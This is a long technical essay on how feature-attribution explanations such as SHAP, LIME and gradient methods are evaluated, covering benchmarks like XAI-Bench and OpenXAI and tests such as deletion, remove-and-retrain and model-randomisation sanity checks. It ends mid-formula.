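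The critics also give examples that aren't yes/no functions. In one, a classifier has classes labelled 0, 1, 4 and 7, and the deciding feature gets a Shapley value of 0 while an irrelevant one gets −0.5. I find this example weak because it averages class labels as if they were quantities, whereas SHAP users normally explain the probability of a class. The regression examples are better. The 2026 overview includes a model that the critics designed to show the problem. It has two real-valued features and a continuous output with a bounded slope, and the deciding feature still gets 0 while the other gets 0.5.

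### The case for the Shapley values

Most of the 99.67% looks harmless. One of Huang and Marques-Silva's examples uses the formula "A and (B or C)", as does one of Compare-xAI's tests. Suppose a lender approves applicants who have an income and either collateral or a guarantor, and refuses someone who has only a guarantor. The missing income guarantees the refusal, so the other two features are irrelevant. The Shapley values are −0.417 for the income, −0.042 for the collateral and +0.083 for the guarantor. A test that checks only whether income ranks first would pass these values, and I doubt that many loan officers would feel misled by them. For someone who doesn't yet know about the income, learning that the applicant has a guarantor raises the chance of approval from 37.5% to 50%.

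SHAP measures how learning a feature's value shifts the expected output. In the two-feature model, learning that $x_2$ is 1 raises the expectation by 0.5 when $x_1$ is unknown, and changing $x_2$ changes the output by 2 whenever $x_1$ is 0. Learning $x_1$ raises the expectation by 0.25 if it comes first and lowers it by 0.25 if it comes second, so the two effects cancel and $x_1$ gets a value of zero.

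The axioms don't guarantee what the critics expect either. Huang and Marques-Silva quote earlier researchers as saying that features without influence get a contribution of zero, but this doesn't imply that a feature with a contribution of zero has no influence. The dummy axiom doesn't apply to $x_2$, which adds 0.5 to the value of the empty set.

This defence follows from the definitions, while the one the critics report is about practice. Their 2026 overview quotes researchers who acknowledge SHAP's limitations but point to its effectiveness, its part in discoveries published in leading journals, and more than 34,000 citations by May 2025. Létoffé and colleagues reply that "rigor cannot be established by popularity" and want researchers to reassess the most significant conclusions that rest on SHAP. NeurIPS rejected *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* in 2023. The paper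 discloses this and recommends reading the public reviews.

The defence is hardest to make for an example like this one, also from Huang and Marques-Silva. An alarm sounds if the power is on and exactly two of three sensors have tripped. The power is on and all three sensors have tripped, so the alarm is silent. The three sensor readings guarantee silence, which makes the power irrelevant, yet it has the largest Shapley value, +0.17 compared with −0.12 for each sensor. A defender would say the value is positive because having power makes an alarm more likely, and the alarm is silent in spite of it. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) rejects this reading because the power plays no role in producing or changing the prediction.

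I think the defence correctly explains what the numbers mean but not how people use them. Someone who wants to change the two-feature model's output and starts with the highest-ranked feature will change $x_2$, but the output will stay the same. A bar chart of SHAP values doesn't show that the zero for $x_1$ comes from two opposite effects cancelling out.

Relevance has a weakness too, because it ignores probability. If three features guarantee a prediction for all but one in a million combinations of the others, they aren't sufficient, and some feature that matters only in that one combination becomes relevant. So, as with marginal and conditional values, a test built on either relevance or Shapley values will fail a perfect implementation of the other. An unused-feature test can't settle which standard is right, since the two-feature model does use $x_2$.

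### When an attribution is no better than a guess

A theorem published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* reaches a related conclusion without the logical standard. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, consider what a user can infer about a model's behaviour from an attribution. Their result, which they first posted as a preprint in 2022, has three conditions:

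- The method is complete, which is another name for Shapley's efficiency axiom: the attributions add up to the prediction's gap from a reference.
- The method is linear, as in Shapley's axiom of that name.
- The class of possible models is moderately rich, a condition that neural networks easily meet.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that any such method can fail to improve on random guessing when someone uses it to infer how the output responds to small changes in a feature, whether the model relies on a spurious feature, or what a person should change to get a better outcome.

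Two models with a single feature show how this can happen. Suppose the feature is spread evenly between 0 and 10 and an applicant's value is 5. Both models give a score of −2.5 below 4 and above 6. Between 4 and 6, model A outputs $x - 5$ and model B outputs $5 - x$. Both give the applicant a score of 0 and have an average score of −2, since scores average 0 between 4 and 6 and are −2.5 over the other 80% of the range. By completeness, the feature's attribution is the applicant's score minus the average, which is +2 for both models. But a slightly higher value raises the applicant's score under model A and lowers it under model B.

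Both models have the same attribution, so any rule for reading it must treat them the same way. If the rule answers "raise it" with some probability, it is right about model A, and wrong about model B, with that probability. Its average accuracy across the two models is therefore 50%, the same as a coin toss. As in the trick with $\alpha$, the attribution depends on the model's output far from the input, and someone can change that output without changing the behaviour the user cares about.

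The theorem is a worst-case result. It shows that an attribution can't rule out a model for which that attribution is misleading, but not how often trained networks resemble models A and B. If an analyst knows that the score rises steadily with the feature, model B is impossible and the +2 becomes informative. The theorem also doesn't cover the plain gradient, which isn't complete. The gradient is +1 for model A and −1 for model B, which is correct for small changes.

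Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first and then querying the model directly, which can outperform many attribution methods that are more complex. For the applicant, two queries at 4.9 and 5.1 are enough to tell the models apart. Changing one feature at a time in the critics' two-feature model also takes two queries. The output stays at 1 at (1, 0) and rises to 1.5 at (0, 1). With 40 features and changes that affect the output only in combination, there are far more possible queries, and the user has to choose which changes to try.

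## XAI-Bench and OpenXAI: scoring methods against a formula

Bilodeau and colleagues settle one question about one applicant by querying the model at 4.9 and 5.1. A benchmark has to score thousands of explanations automatically, often by treating a formula's result as correct. One of XAI-Bench's metrics uses the Shapley formula, and OpenXAI uses the coefficients of a logistic regression. Both are exact and easy to check, but each measures one particular property of the model, so a method that correctly measures a different property gets a low score.

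### Data with a known distribution

Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*, built XAI-Bench because conditional value functions are hard to compute on real data. Computing the expected output for people who share three of an applicant's features requires many rows that match on all three, and real datasets rarely have them. XAI-Bench generates its own data, mostly from a multivariate normal distribution, so a formula gives the exact distribution of the unknown features given the known ones. The user sets the correlation between features. A second formula turns the features into labels, and the researchers train an ordinary model on 1,000 rows and score the explanations for 100 other rows.

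XAI-Bench has five metrics:

- Faithfulness is the correlation between the attributions and the changes in output when one feature at a time gives way to values that fit the others.
- Monotonicity is the share of steps, going from the most to the least important feature, at which a feature changes the output more than the next one does.
- Infidelity is the squared gap between the change in output that the attributions imply and the actual change.
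- GT-Shapley ("GT" for ground truth) is the correlation between the attributions and exact Shapley values.
- Remove-and-retrain, or ROAR, measures the effect of features on a model trained again without the top-ranked ones.

The printed formula for monotonicity counts the steps at which the effect grows, the opposite of what the paper's text describes. An implementation of the printed formula would therefore reward a reversed ranking.

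This table shows the methods' scores on a small neural network trained on five features with a pairwise correlation of 0.5. SHAPR is Liu and colleagues' version of the conditional method by Aas and colleagues. L2X picks the features that carry the most information about the output, and breakDown picks features greedily by their effect on the output.

| Metric | SHAP | SHAPR | LIME | MAPLE | L2X | breakDown | Random |
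|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.651 | 0.799 | 0.524 | 0.478 | 0.000 | 0.110 | 0.002 |
| Monotonicity | 0.537 | 0.550 | 0.517 | 0.543 | 0.535 | 0.562 | 0.525 |
| ROAR | 0.455 | 0.465 | 0.432 | 0.432 | 0.365 | 0.329 | 0.380 |
| GT-Shapley | 0.810 | 0.930 | 0.711 | 0.530 | −0.014 | −0.127 | 0.004 |
| Infidelity (lower is better) | 0.050 | 0.036 | 0.053 | 0.019 | 0.025 | 0.126 | 0.114 |

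The best-scoring method depends on the metric. Liu and colleagues note that breakDown is last on GT-Shapley and first on monotonicity, which they explain by its greedy choice of features. Its lead on monotonicity is tiny, though, since random numbers score 0.525. More oddly, L2X comes second on infidelity even though its attributions have no correlation with the Shapley values. On a simulated version of a wine-quality dataset, SHAPR again leads on GT-Shapley with 0.945, but its ROAR score of 0.549 is well below the random explanation's 0.698.

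Liu and colleagues also found that explanations became less faithful as features became more correlated. LIME lost up to 90% of its score at a correlation of 0.99. Part of this drop probably comes from the metric. In a linear model, removing a feature this way changes the output by the feature's weight times the part of its value that the other features can't predict. The exact marginal Shapley value is the weight times the feature's full distance from its average. With five features and a correlation of 0.99, the unpredictable part has a correlation of only about 0.11 with the feature's value, so even exact marginal Shapley values would score badly.

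### Infidelity and the choice of perturbation

The infidelity metric comes from Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*. For a model $f$, an input $x$ and attributions $\phi$, it is

$$\text{INFD}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Bigl[\bigl(I^\top \phi - [f(x) - f(x - I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

$I$ is a random change subtracted from the input. $I^\top \phi$ multiplies each feature's change by its attribution and sums the results to get the predicted drop in output. The bracket is the actual drop.

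The formula treats attributions as slopes. In the earlier model, each year of age adds 2 points of risk, the average age is 40 and the patient is 50. Making the patient one year younger lowers the output by 2. An explanation that gives age its slope of 2 predicts this exactly and has an infidelity of 0. SHAP gives age 20 points, and putting this number into the formula unchanged predicts a drop of 20, for a squared error of 324. Dividing the 20 points by the 10 years between the patient and the average turns them back into a slope. Yeh and colleagues warn about this difference and recommend comparing the two kinds of attribution separately.

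Infidelity is really a family of metrics, because the researcher chooses the distribution of $I$. Yeh and colleagues proved that several existing methods are the best possible explanation under some choice:

- With a tiny change to one feature at a time, the best explanation is the gradient.
- When the researcher sets one feature at a time to zero, the best explanation, multiplied by the input, is the change in output that each removal causes.
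- When the researcher switches random sets of features off, with probabilities that match Shapley's weights, the best explanation, multiplied by the input, is the Shapley value.

Yeh and colleagues present this as a strength, since one measure unifies many methods and suggests new ones. For a benchmark it's a problem, because the choice of perturbations largely determines which method scores best. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) argues more generally that each metric attributes a particular claim to the explanation and tests that claim, so a user has to justify the claim before the score means anything.

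### The value function inside GT-Shapley

Liu and colleagues define GT-Shapley with the conditional value function. Their software also offers the marginal one, and in their guide to the metrics they follow Chen and colleagues in recommending it for explaining why a model refused a loan. A user who keeps the paper's definition will therefore score SHAP against conditional Shapley values, which the guide advises against for that purpose.

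Suppose a model has three yes/no features and outputs $4x_2 + 4x_3$. Each feature is 1 in half of the rows, $x_1$ always equals $x_2$, and $x_3$ is independent of both. At (1, 1, 1) the output is 8 and the average is 4, so the attributions must add up to 4. The marginal values are 0 for $x_1$ and 2 for each of the others. The conditional values are 1 for $x_1$, 1 for $x_2$ and 2 for $x_3$, because $x_1$ and $x_2$ split the 2 points that the marginal values give to $x_2$ alone.

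| Explanation | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | GT-Shapley score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact conditional Shapley values | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Exact marginal Shapley values | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| All the credit to $x_3$ | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 |

A program that computes marginal values without any error gets 0.5. The explanation in the last row gives $x_2$ nothing, although the model adds 4 points for it, yet this explanation gets a perfect score because a correlation does not change when all the numbers are multiplied by the same positive factor or have the same constant added. *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021), which describes the XAI-Bench metrics, also lists a version that uses the mean squared error. With that version, the last row would have the largest error, 2, but the marginal values would still count as wrong, with an error of 0.67.

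In the results table, SHAP scores 0.810 and SHAPR scores 0.930, a gap one would expect from this choice alone. Liu and colleagues make the same point, noting that SHAPR's designers built it for dependent features. The gap is not evidence that the SHAP software estimates marginal values badly.

### Coefficients as the correct answer

*OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022) also objects that XAI-Bench's labels come from a rule that a trained model may not follow, as with planted patterns. This objection mostly doesn't apply, because XAI-Bench's formulas use the trained model's outputs.

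OpenXAI's own ground truth also comes from the model. For a logistic regression, the correct explanation of every prediction is the list of the model's coefficients. OpenXAI scores explanations against this list with the six agreement measures that Krishna and colleagues devised to compare explanation methods with each other. On data about home-equity loans, with 23 features, the results were extreme:

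| Method | Feature agreement | Rank agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| LIME | 0.910 | 0.682 |
| Gradient times Input | 0.205 | 0.029 |
| SHAP | 0.195 | 0.029 |
| Random | 0.149 | 0.046 |

SHAP did worse than random numbers on rank agreement because a coefficient is a slope, while SHAP reports contributions. Suppose a lender's logistic regression has two features, both scaled to run from 0 to 1 as in OpenXAI. Earlier defaults have a coefficient of 4 and an average of 0.10, and loan size has a coefficient of 1 and an average of 0.30. As in the age example, a contribution (here in log odds) is the coefficient times the feature's value minus its average, with the subtraction done first.

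| | Earlier defaults | Loan size |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | 4 | 1 |
| Applicant A's value | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| Contribution for A | 4 × 0.05 = 0.2 | 1 × 0.60 = 0.6 |
| Applicant B's value | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Contribution for B | 4 × 0.50 = 2.0 | 1 × 0.10 = 0.1 |

Both rankings put earlier defaults first for applicant B. They differ for applicant A because A has barely more defaults than the average applicant and wants an unusually large loan. An exact SHAP calculation therefore passes for B and fails for A. But a method that gives every applicant the same list, (4, 1), gets a perfect score.

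Integrated Gradients gets a perfect score in OpenXAI because of one setting. The method usually multiplies the averaged slopes by the input's distance from the baseline, but Agarwal and colleagues turned this multiplication off. If it were on, with an all-zero baseline, Integrated Gradients would rank the features of a logistic regression exactly as Gradient times Input does, and its rank agreement would fall from 1.000 to 0.029.

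### Adding noise to the important features

For neural networks there are no coefficients to compare with, so OpenXAI relies on two perturbation metrics. The "prediction gap on important features", or PGI, is

$$\text{PGI} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,|f(x) - f(x')|\,\bigr],$$

where $x'$ is the input after adding a little random noise to the features that the explanation ranks highest. Higher is better. PGU does the same with the unimportant features, so lower is better. OpenXAI draws 100 noisy copies, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and summarises the results over all possible numbers of top features.

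The noise is the same size for every feature and doesn't depend on the applicant's value. In the lender's model, noise on earlier defaults moves applicant A's log odds by 0.32 on average and noise on loan size moves them by 0.08, so the explanation that ranks by coefficient scores higher on PGI. Setting the top feature to its average instead, as Chen and colleagues did on the LendingClub model, moves the log odds by 0.2 for earlier defaults and 0.6 for loan size, so SHAP's ranking scores higher for the same model and applicant.

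For a logistic regression, PGI and PGU therefore repeat the comparison with the coefficients. On the home-equity data, SHAP's PGI was 0.045, close to the random explanation's 0.039, while the gradient methods and LIME had 0.076. One difference in definition is enough to explain why SHAP did badly on all eight of OpenXAI's faithfulness metrics. Under Compare-xAI's rule, these metrics would be redundant tests.

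### Equally accurate models and the AXE metric

A Rashomon set is a group of models that predict about equally well but may work differently internally. In *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) argue that a good metric should help people tell such models apart, and that existing metrics fail in two ways.

Their first complaint is that researchers can set up a perturbation metric so that exactly SHAP's or LIME's explanation gets the best possible score. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025), the longer paper behind this one, gives the derivation. Suppose a metric measures how well an explanation predicts the model's output at artificial points around the input. The explanation with the smallest error scores best, and it can be computed. With squared error and random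 noise around the input, it is LIME's explanation, which becomes the gradient as the noise shrinks. If the points instead come from replacing features with their averages, with suitable weights, the best explanation is SHAP's. This is close to what Yeh and colleagues had proved for infidelity. It fits PGI less well than the 2026 paper suggests, because PGI uses only the order of the features, not the sizes of their attributions. The lender's example still shows how the type of perturbation can determine which method scores best.

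The second complaint concerns benchmarks with one fixed answer per data point. A benchmark that marks the dog in a photograph as the correct region rewards the same explanation for a classifier that uses the dog and for one that uses the grass behind it. Rawal and colleagues extend this to coefficients. Models with coefficients (0.7, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.3) weigh the features differently, yet the agreement measures give any explanation the same score for both. The scores match because the measures check only order and sign. If the second model's coefficients were (0.3, 0.7), the correct ranking would flip, so this ground truth does depend on the model, though not on the applicant.

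Their alternative, AXE, tests whether the features an explanation ranks highest are enough to predict the model's output. For each data point, it takes the top $n$ features, finds the $k$ rows closest to the point on those features alone, and uses the model's predictions for these rows to guess its prediction for the point. The score is the share of correct guesses. AXE never queries the model on an artificial input.

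Rawal and colleagues illustrate this with four clusters of points centred on (2, 2), (−2, 2), (−2, −2) and (2, −2), and a model that outputs 1 if the first feature is positive. A correct explanation for the point (2, 2) ranks the first feature higher. The nearest rows on that feature all have an output of 1, so AXE scores the correct explanation at about 1.0. The nearest rows on the second feature have a mixture of 1s and 0s, so the wrong explanation scores about 0.5. PGI scores both explanations at 0 unless the noise is large enough to push the point across the boundary two units away, and with that much noise many of the noisy points look unlike any real data.

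The main test uses models rigged, like the one in Compare-xAI's fragility test, to hide their use of sex or race by switching to harmless "foil" features on artificial inputs. The researchers wrote explanations by hand, some naming the protected feature and others naming a foil, and checked which scored higher. They ran ten cases on data about German borrowers, criminal defendants and crime in US communities. AXE scored the explanation naming the protected feature higher in all ten, at 0.955 to 1.000 against 0.680 to 0.765 for the foils. PGI failed in three cases and PGU in seven, so together they did about as well as guessing.

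This is good evidence that a metric shouldn't query a model on artificial inputs when someone may have rigged its behavior on them. But it's an easy case for AXE, because one feature determines each prediction.

Duplicate features make AXE's limits clearer. If a model outputs $x_2$ and $x_1$ always equals $x_2$, an explanation that ranks $x_1$ first gets a perfect AXE score, because $x_1$ predicts the output perfectly. AXE uses only the data, the predictions and the explanations, so two models with the same predictions on every row get the same score for any given explanation, even if one uses an applicant's sex directly and the other infers it from her other details. Rawal and colleagues want explanations to show differences in how models work and to ignore behaviour outside the data. These requirements conflict for the two models, and AXE satisfies the second. Its scores are closer to the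 conditional side of the Shapley dispute, although it needs no value function.

### What a formula is good at catching

Formula-based answers are exact, reproducible and inexpensive, since nobody has to recruit annotators. Two laboratories that run the same code should get the same reference values. OpenXAI provides trained models and fixes the random seeds, and Liu and colleagues report means and standard deviations over ten trials. Exact Shapley values are quick to compute only for models with few features, though, since 30 features already have more than a billion feature sets.

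A formula is most useful when it gives the quantity that the method is trying to estimate. LIME estimates slopes, and a logistic regression's slopes are proportional to its coefficients, so LIME's shortfall in OpenXAI is a real error. Its rank agreement was 0.985 on the diabetes data with 8 features, 0.875 on income data with 13, 0.951 on heart data with 15 and 0.682 on the home-equity data with 23. OpenXAI gave LIME 1,000 samples each time, which may be too few for the largest of these models. A developer could check by raising the number. Too few samples probably also explain L2X's near-zero scores in XAI-Bench, because its inventors trained it on a million samples and Liu and colleagues gave it 1,000.

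SHAP could get an equally fair test with almost no extra work. In XAI-Bench, the user can select the marginal value function. In OpenXAI, one would replace each coefficient with the coefficient times the feature's value minus its average, and have SHAP explain the log odds.

Liu and colleagues regard human trials as the only foolproof way to evaluate explanation methods. They offer XAI-Bench as a way to find failures before those trials, and don't claim that high scores make a method useful.

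Researchers still use both benchmarks. Rawal and colleagues ran seven explanation methods through OpenXAI in 2025 and reported that the random explanation ranked particularly well on PGI and PGU. This seems to conflict with Agarwal and colleagues' results, in which the random explanation had the lowest PGI on both the home-equity and the income data, so the settings probably differed. *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks* (2026) uses XAI-Bench's linear, non-linear and piecewise data to compare LIME, SHAP and random numbers with networks that produce a separate linear model for each input. The weights of these linear models are slopes, but GT-Shapley is meant for contributions. Anyone who scores these networks with GT-Shapley has to multiply each weight by the feature's value first, or the networks will lose points for the same reason SHAP does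 in OpenXAI.

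## Tests that remove features or randomise the model

Like infidelity and PGI, deletion, insertion and remove-and-retrain change a model's input and measure the effect. Another test replaces the model's weights with random numbers and checks whether the explanation changes. The results of all these tests depend heavily on how the researcher changes the input or weights.

### Deletion, insertion and the choice of baseline

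Deletion replaces the highest-ranked feature with a baseline value, then the second-highest, and so on, and adds up the outputs the model gives after each step. A low total is good, because removing important features should lower the output quickly. Insertion starts from an input made entirely of baseline values and restores the real values in the same order, so a high total is good.

Take a model that outputs $x_1 + 2x_2$ and the input (3, 1), where the output is 5.

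| Baseline | Drop from replacing $x_1$ | Drop from replacing $x_2$ | Deletion total, $x_1$ first | Deletion total, $x_2$ first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 3 | 2 | 2 + 0 = 2 | 3 + 0 = 3 |
| (2.5, 0) | 0.5 | 2 | 4.5 + 2.5 = 7 | 3 + 2.5 = 5.5 |

With a baseline of (0, 0), the explanation that ranks $x_1$ first scores better, while with (2.5, 0) the one that ranks $x_2$ first does. Insertion gives the same result, by 8 to 7 with the first baseline and 9.5 to 8 with the second. Zero is a common default, and (2.5, 0) would be a natural choice if the features had those averages. If they did and were independent, SHAP would assign 0.5 to $x_1$ and 2 to $x_2$, so it would lose under the first baseline and win under the second. Gradient times Input assigns 3 and 2, so its results are reversed, although neither method has made a mistake.

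Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, proved a general version of this for linear models. With a baseline of zero, the best methods are Gradient times Input, Integrated Gradients, Occlusion (which removes one feature at a time) and RISE (which averages the output over random masks). They conclude that the plain gradient and SmoothGrad are best if the test adds random noise to a feature instead of replacing it, but this second proof has a sign error. The noise lies between 0 and 1, so it raises each feature by 0.5 on average, and following the gradient's order then gives the highest deletion total, when the best method should give the lowest. The result would hold if the noise lowered the features. Either way, only the slopes affect the ranking, as with the noise in OpenXAI's PGI metric.

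The team also tested more than 15 methods on ResNet50, a network trained on the ImageNet photo collection. They used 11 baselines, including random noise, single values such as zero or the mean, shuffled pixels and versions of the image with only some of its frequencies. The deletion ranking varied so much between them that a researcher could choose a baseline to favour a particular method.

The insertion ranking was much steadier across baselines, but for a bad reason. About 80% of the insertion score came from steps at which the image was still very unlike the training data, so insertion mostly favours the method that makes the image resemble that data fastest. Most of the deletion score comes from early steps, while the image is still largely intact. Other researchers had proposed subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score to get a stable ranking, but Picard and colleagues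 found that this difference also depended on the baseline.

These results show that the rankings disagree, but not which one is right. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) could check this in *AttributionLab* because they set a network's weights by hand and so knew which pixels it used. They compared each metric's ranking of explanation methods with a ranking based on those pixels. When the network behaved unpredictably on colours outside its design, as a trained network might on unfamiliar inputs, the rank correlation was 0.02 for insertion and 0.47 for deletion. Without this behaviour, the correlations were 0.42 and 0.61. The unpredictable behaviour therefore affected insertion more than deletion, but neither metric was very accurate even without it.

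Picard and colleagues want a baseline that removes information but keeps the image similar to those the network was trained on. They measured information removal by how far the network's class scores fell, and similarity by the distance to the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. The existing baselines that removed more information also produced images less like the training images. Filling the gaps with an image generator isn't a good solution either. If a network recognises a husky by the snow behind it, the generator may fill the gap with more snow, so the feature the network relies on is still there.

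Their remedy is to compute a separate baseline for each network. An optimiser searches for an image that brings the activations just before the network's last layer as close to zero as possible, while keeping the average frequency content of the training images. This baseline offered a better trade-off between the two properties than existing ones. But the optimiser may not find the best image, and a better trade-off isn't evidence that the resulting ranking of methods is correct. A comparison with a known answer, like the one in *AttributionLab*, would test that more directly.

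Researchers still use different baselines, which Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) list in *Does Explainability Transfer?* among the reasons why studies of the same methods report conflicting results.

When a method scores badly on deletion, a good first check is to rerun the test with the method's own baseline. On a linear model, a correct implementation then gets the best possible score, so a remaining shortfall points to a bug or a sampling error. If the score recovers, the method and the original test defined a missing feature differently. The result is harder to interpret with a neural network, because the prediction may also fall when the altered image confuses the network.

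### Retraining the model after each removal

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much of the damage comes from unfamiliar images. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and a classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. But a new classifier that they trained on the damaged photographs reached 63.53%, so most of the useful information was still there. Their test, remove-and-retrain (the ROAR metric in XAI-Bench), therefore works as follows:

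1. Explain every training and test image with the original model.
2. In each image, replace the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

The better an explanation identifies the features a model relies on, the more the model's accuracy should fall when those features are removed. Hooker and colleagues ran this test for 18 methods on three photo datasets, training each network five times, for a total of 1,350 training runs. As controls, they used a random ranking and an edge filter, neither of which uses the model.

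The plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative signals on the way back through the network, were popular at the time, but all did worse than the random ranking at every level. SmoothGrad was no better. Two variants, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better than the random ranking. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the gradients of the noisy copies before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed scattered pixels.

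Later work suggests that this difference in shape explains part of the result. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran ROAR on small photographs, and smoothing one method's maps raised its score to match the best. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found the same pattern on three datasets. Blurring a map doesn't use the model, so it can't add information about the model, yet it often improved the score. The likely reason is that a retrained network can guess a missing pixel from its neighbours but can't guess a missing patch. A high ROAR score may therefore partly reflect a smooth map. Several studies also criticised the fixed replacement value, as *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) recounts. A variant called ROAD was one response, but Song and colleagues found that it also favours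 blurry maps.

A more basic problem with ROAR, which its designers acknowledge, is that the retrained model isn't the one the method explained. They argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely also informative to the original model. *GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR as more of a measure of how well a method finds the dataset's key features.

Duplicate features can make ROAR misjudge a correct explanation. In the earlier example, the model outputs $x_2$, and $x_1$ is an exact copy of $x_2$. Suppose the label is also $x_2$. A correct marginal explanation ranks $x_2$ first, so ROAR removes it and trains a new model, which learns to use $x_1$ and keeps accuracy at 100%. The correct explanation therefore looks useless, and an explanation that ranks the unused $x_1$ first gets the same result.

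With a third feature, the correct explanation can even score worse on ROAR. Let the model output $3x_2 + 2x_3$, where $x_3$ is independent and each feature is 1 in half of the rows. At (1, 1, 1) the marginal Shapley values are 0, 1.5 and 1, so ROAR removes $x_2$ first and the retrained model performs just as well. The conditional values are 0.75, 0.75 and 1, so ROAR removes $x_3$ first and the retrained model can't recover it. At this first step, ROAR favours the conditional values.

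Hooker and colleagues remove features in stages because they expected accuracy to drop suddenly once the last copy of a redundant feature is gone. On artificial data with 4 informative features out of 16, ROAR correctly showed that a ranking was reversed, because accuracy held until 75% of the features were gone. Deletion without retraining made the same ranking look good. But looking for a sudden drop doesn't help with the two identical features, because both rankings produce the same curve. Hooker and colleagues also advise masking, before retraining, any inputs that the model is known to ignore. That would fix the two-feature case, but it requires knowing which inputs the model uses, and it wouldn't help if the model gave $x_1$ a tiny weight.

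If accuracy falls steeply, a developer can conclude that the removed features must have carried information that the others lack. A flat curve could mean that the ranking is wrong, that other features carry the same information, or that the removed pixels were too scattered. The developer can narrow this down by training a model on only the top-ranked features. If that model does well, the method found informative features, and redundancy is the more likely explanation. Hooker and colleagues found that this reversed test hardly separated the methods when used as a benchmark, but it can still help to diagnose a single method.

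### Randomising the model's weights

An edge detector, which traces the outlines in a photograph, can produce a picture that looks like a good explanation, even though it uses neither the model nor the training data. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) presents a test to catch explanation methods that behave like this. The test replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working back to the input, and compares the explanation at each stage with the original. An explanation that depends on what the model has learned should change.

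The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed the model randomisation test. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed, since their maps stayed almost the same however much of the network was randomised. These are one failure, because Guided Grad-CAM multiplies Grad-CAM's map by guided backpropagation's.

The results for Integrated Gradients and Gradient times Input depended on how the researchers compared the maps. The maps still looked like the original photograph, and the rank correlation stayed high if the researchers ignored the signs of the attributions. With the signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Both methods multiply a slope by the input, so a black pixel coded as 0 gets an attribution of 0 whatever the slope. This preserves the outline of a handwritten digit on a black background even when the slopes are random.

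In a second test, the team shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised them. For example, if an explanation of a medical scan stays the same when the model is trained on random diagnoses, it can't show how scans relate to diagnoses. The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially, but guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit.

Critics have disputed what these failures show. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) reports an objection by Sundararajan and Ankur Taly, two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients, that the method passes when the comparison includes signs. The original results already showed this, so the dispute is mainly about which comparison to use. The choice still affects results. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied two correlation measures to the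 same maps and found more similarity with one than with the other.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object to the choice of task. An image of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so a trained network and a random one might both respond to it and have much the same correct map. They built tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one, they placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from a fixed group of classes. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation each highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for the random one.

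Yona and Greenfeld offer only example maps, but these are enough to show that guided backpropagation can respond to what a model has learned. The original failure still matters, because someone using guided backpropagation on ordinary digit images couldn't tell a trained network from a random one. Since both methods now pass, they conclude that a carefully run test may be too weak to separate them.

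Binder and colleagues show that the scores are unreliable for ranking methods, for two reasons:

- Noise looks like sensitivity. SSIM, a standard measure of image similarity, is close to zero for two unrelated random maps, so a method that returned new random numbers every time would score almost perfectly. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which helps them pass.
- A partly random network may still behave much as before. If the lower layers ignore a feature, such as the surface of a lake, it has no effect whatever the upper layers do, and a correct explanation gives it zero both times. In ResNet-34, which has connections that skip over layers, randomising one late layer left the class scores strongly correlated with the originals. A correct explanation should then barely change.

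They also replaced the highest-ranked regions with blurred copies. In that test, the gradient methods did worse than guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output back through the network layer by layer. LRP does poorly under weight randomisation, and Binder and several of his co-authors invented it, but the two arguments above don't depend on that. The researchers recommend using the randomisation test only to check whether randomisation changes an explanation at all, and not to compare methods that pass.

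*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) revised the model parameter randomisation test (MPRT). The revised version, Smooth MPRT, averages the explanations of 50 noisy copies of the input before comparing them, and it randomises the network from the input layer upwards. The gradient methods did worse under this version, as one would expect if noise had been helping them. But the largest gap between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another.

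Efficient MPRT randomises all the weights at once and doesn't compare the maps directly. It computes

$$\frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)},$$

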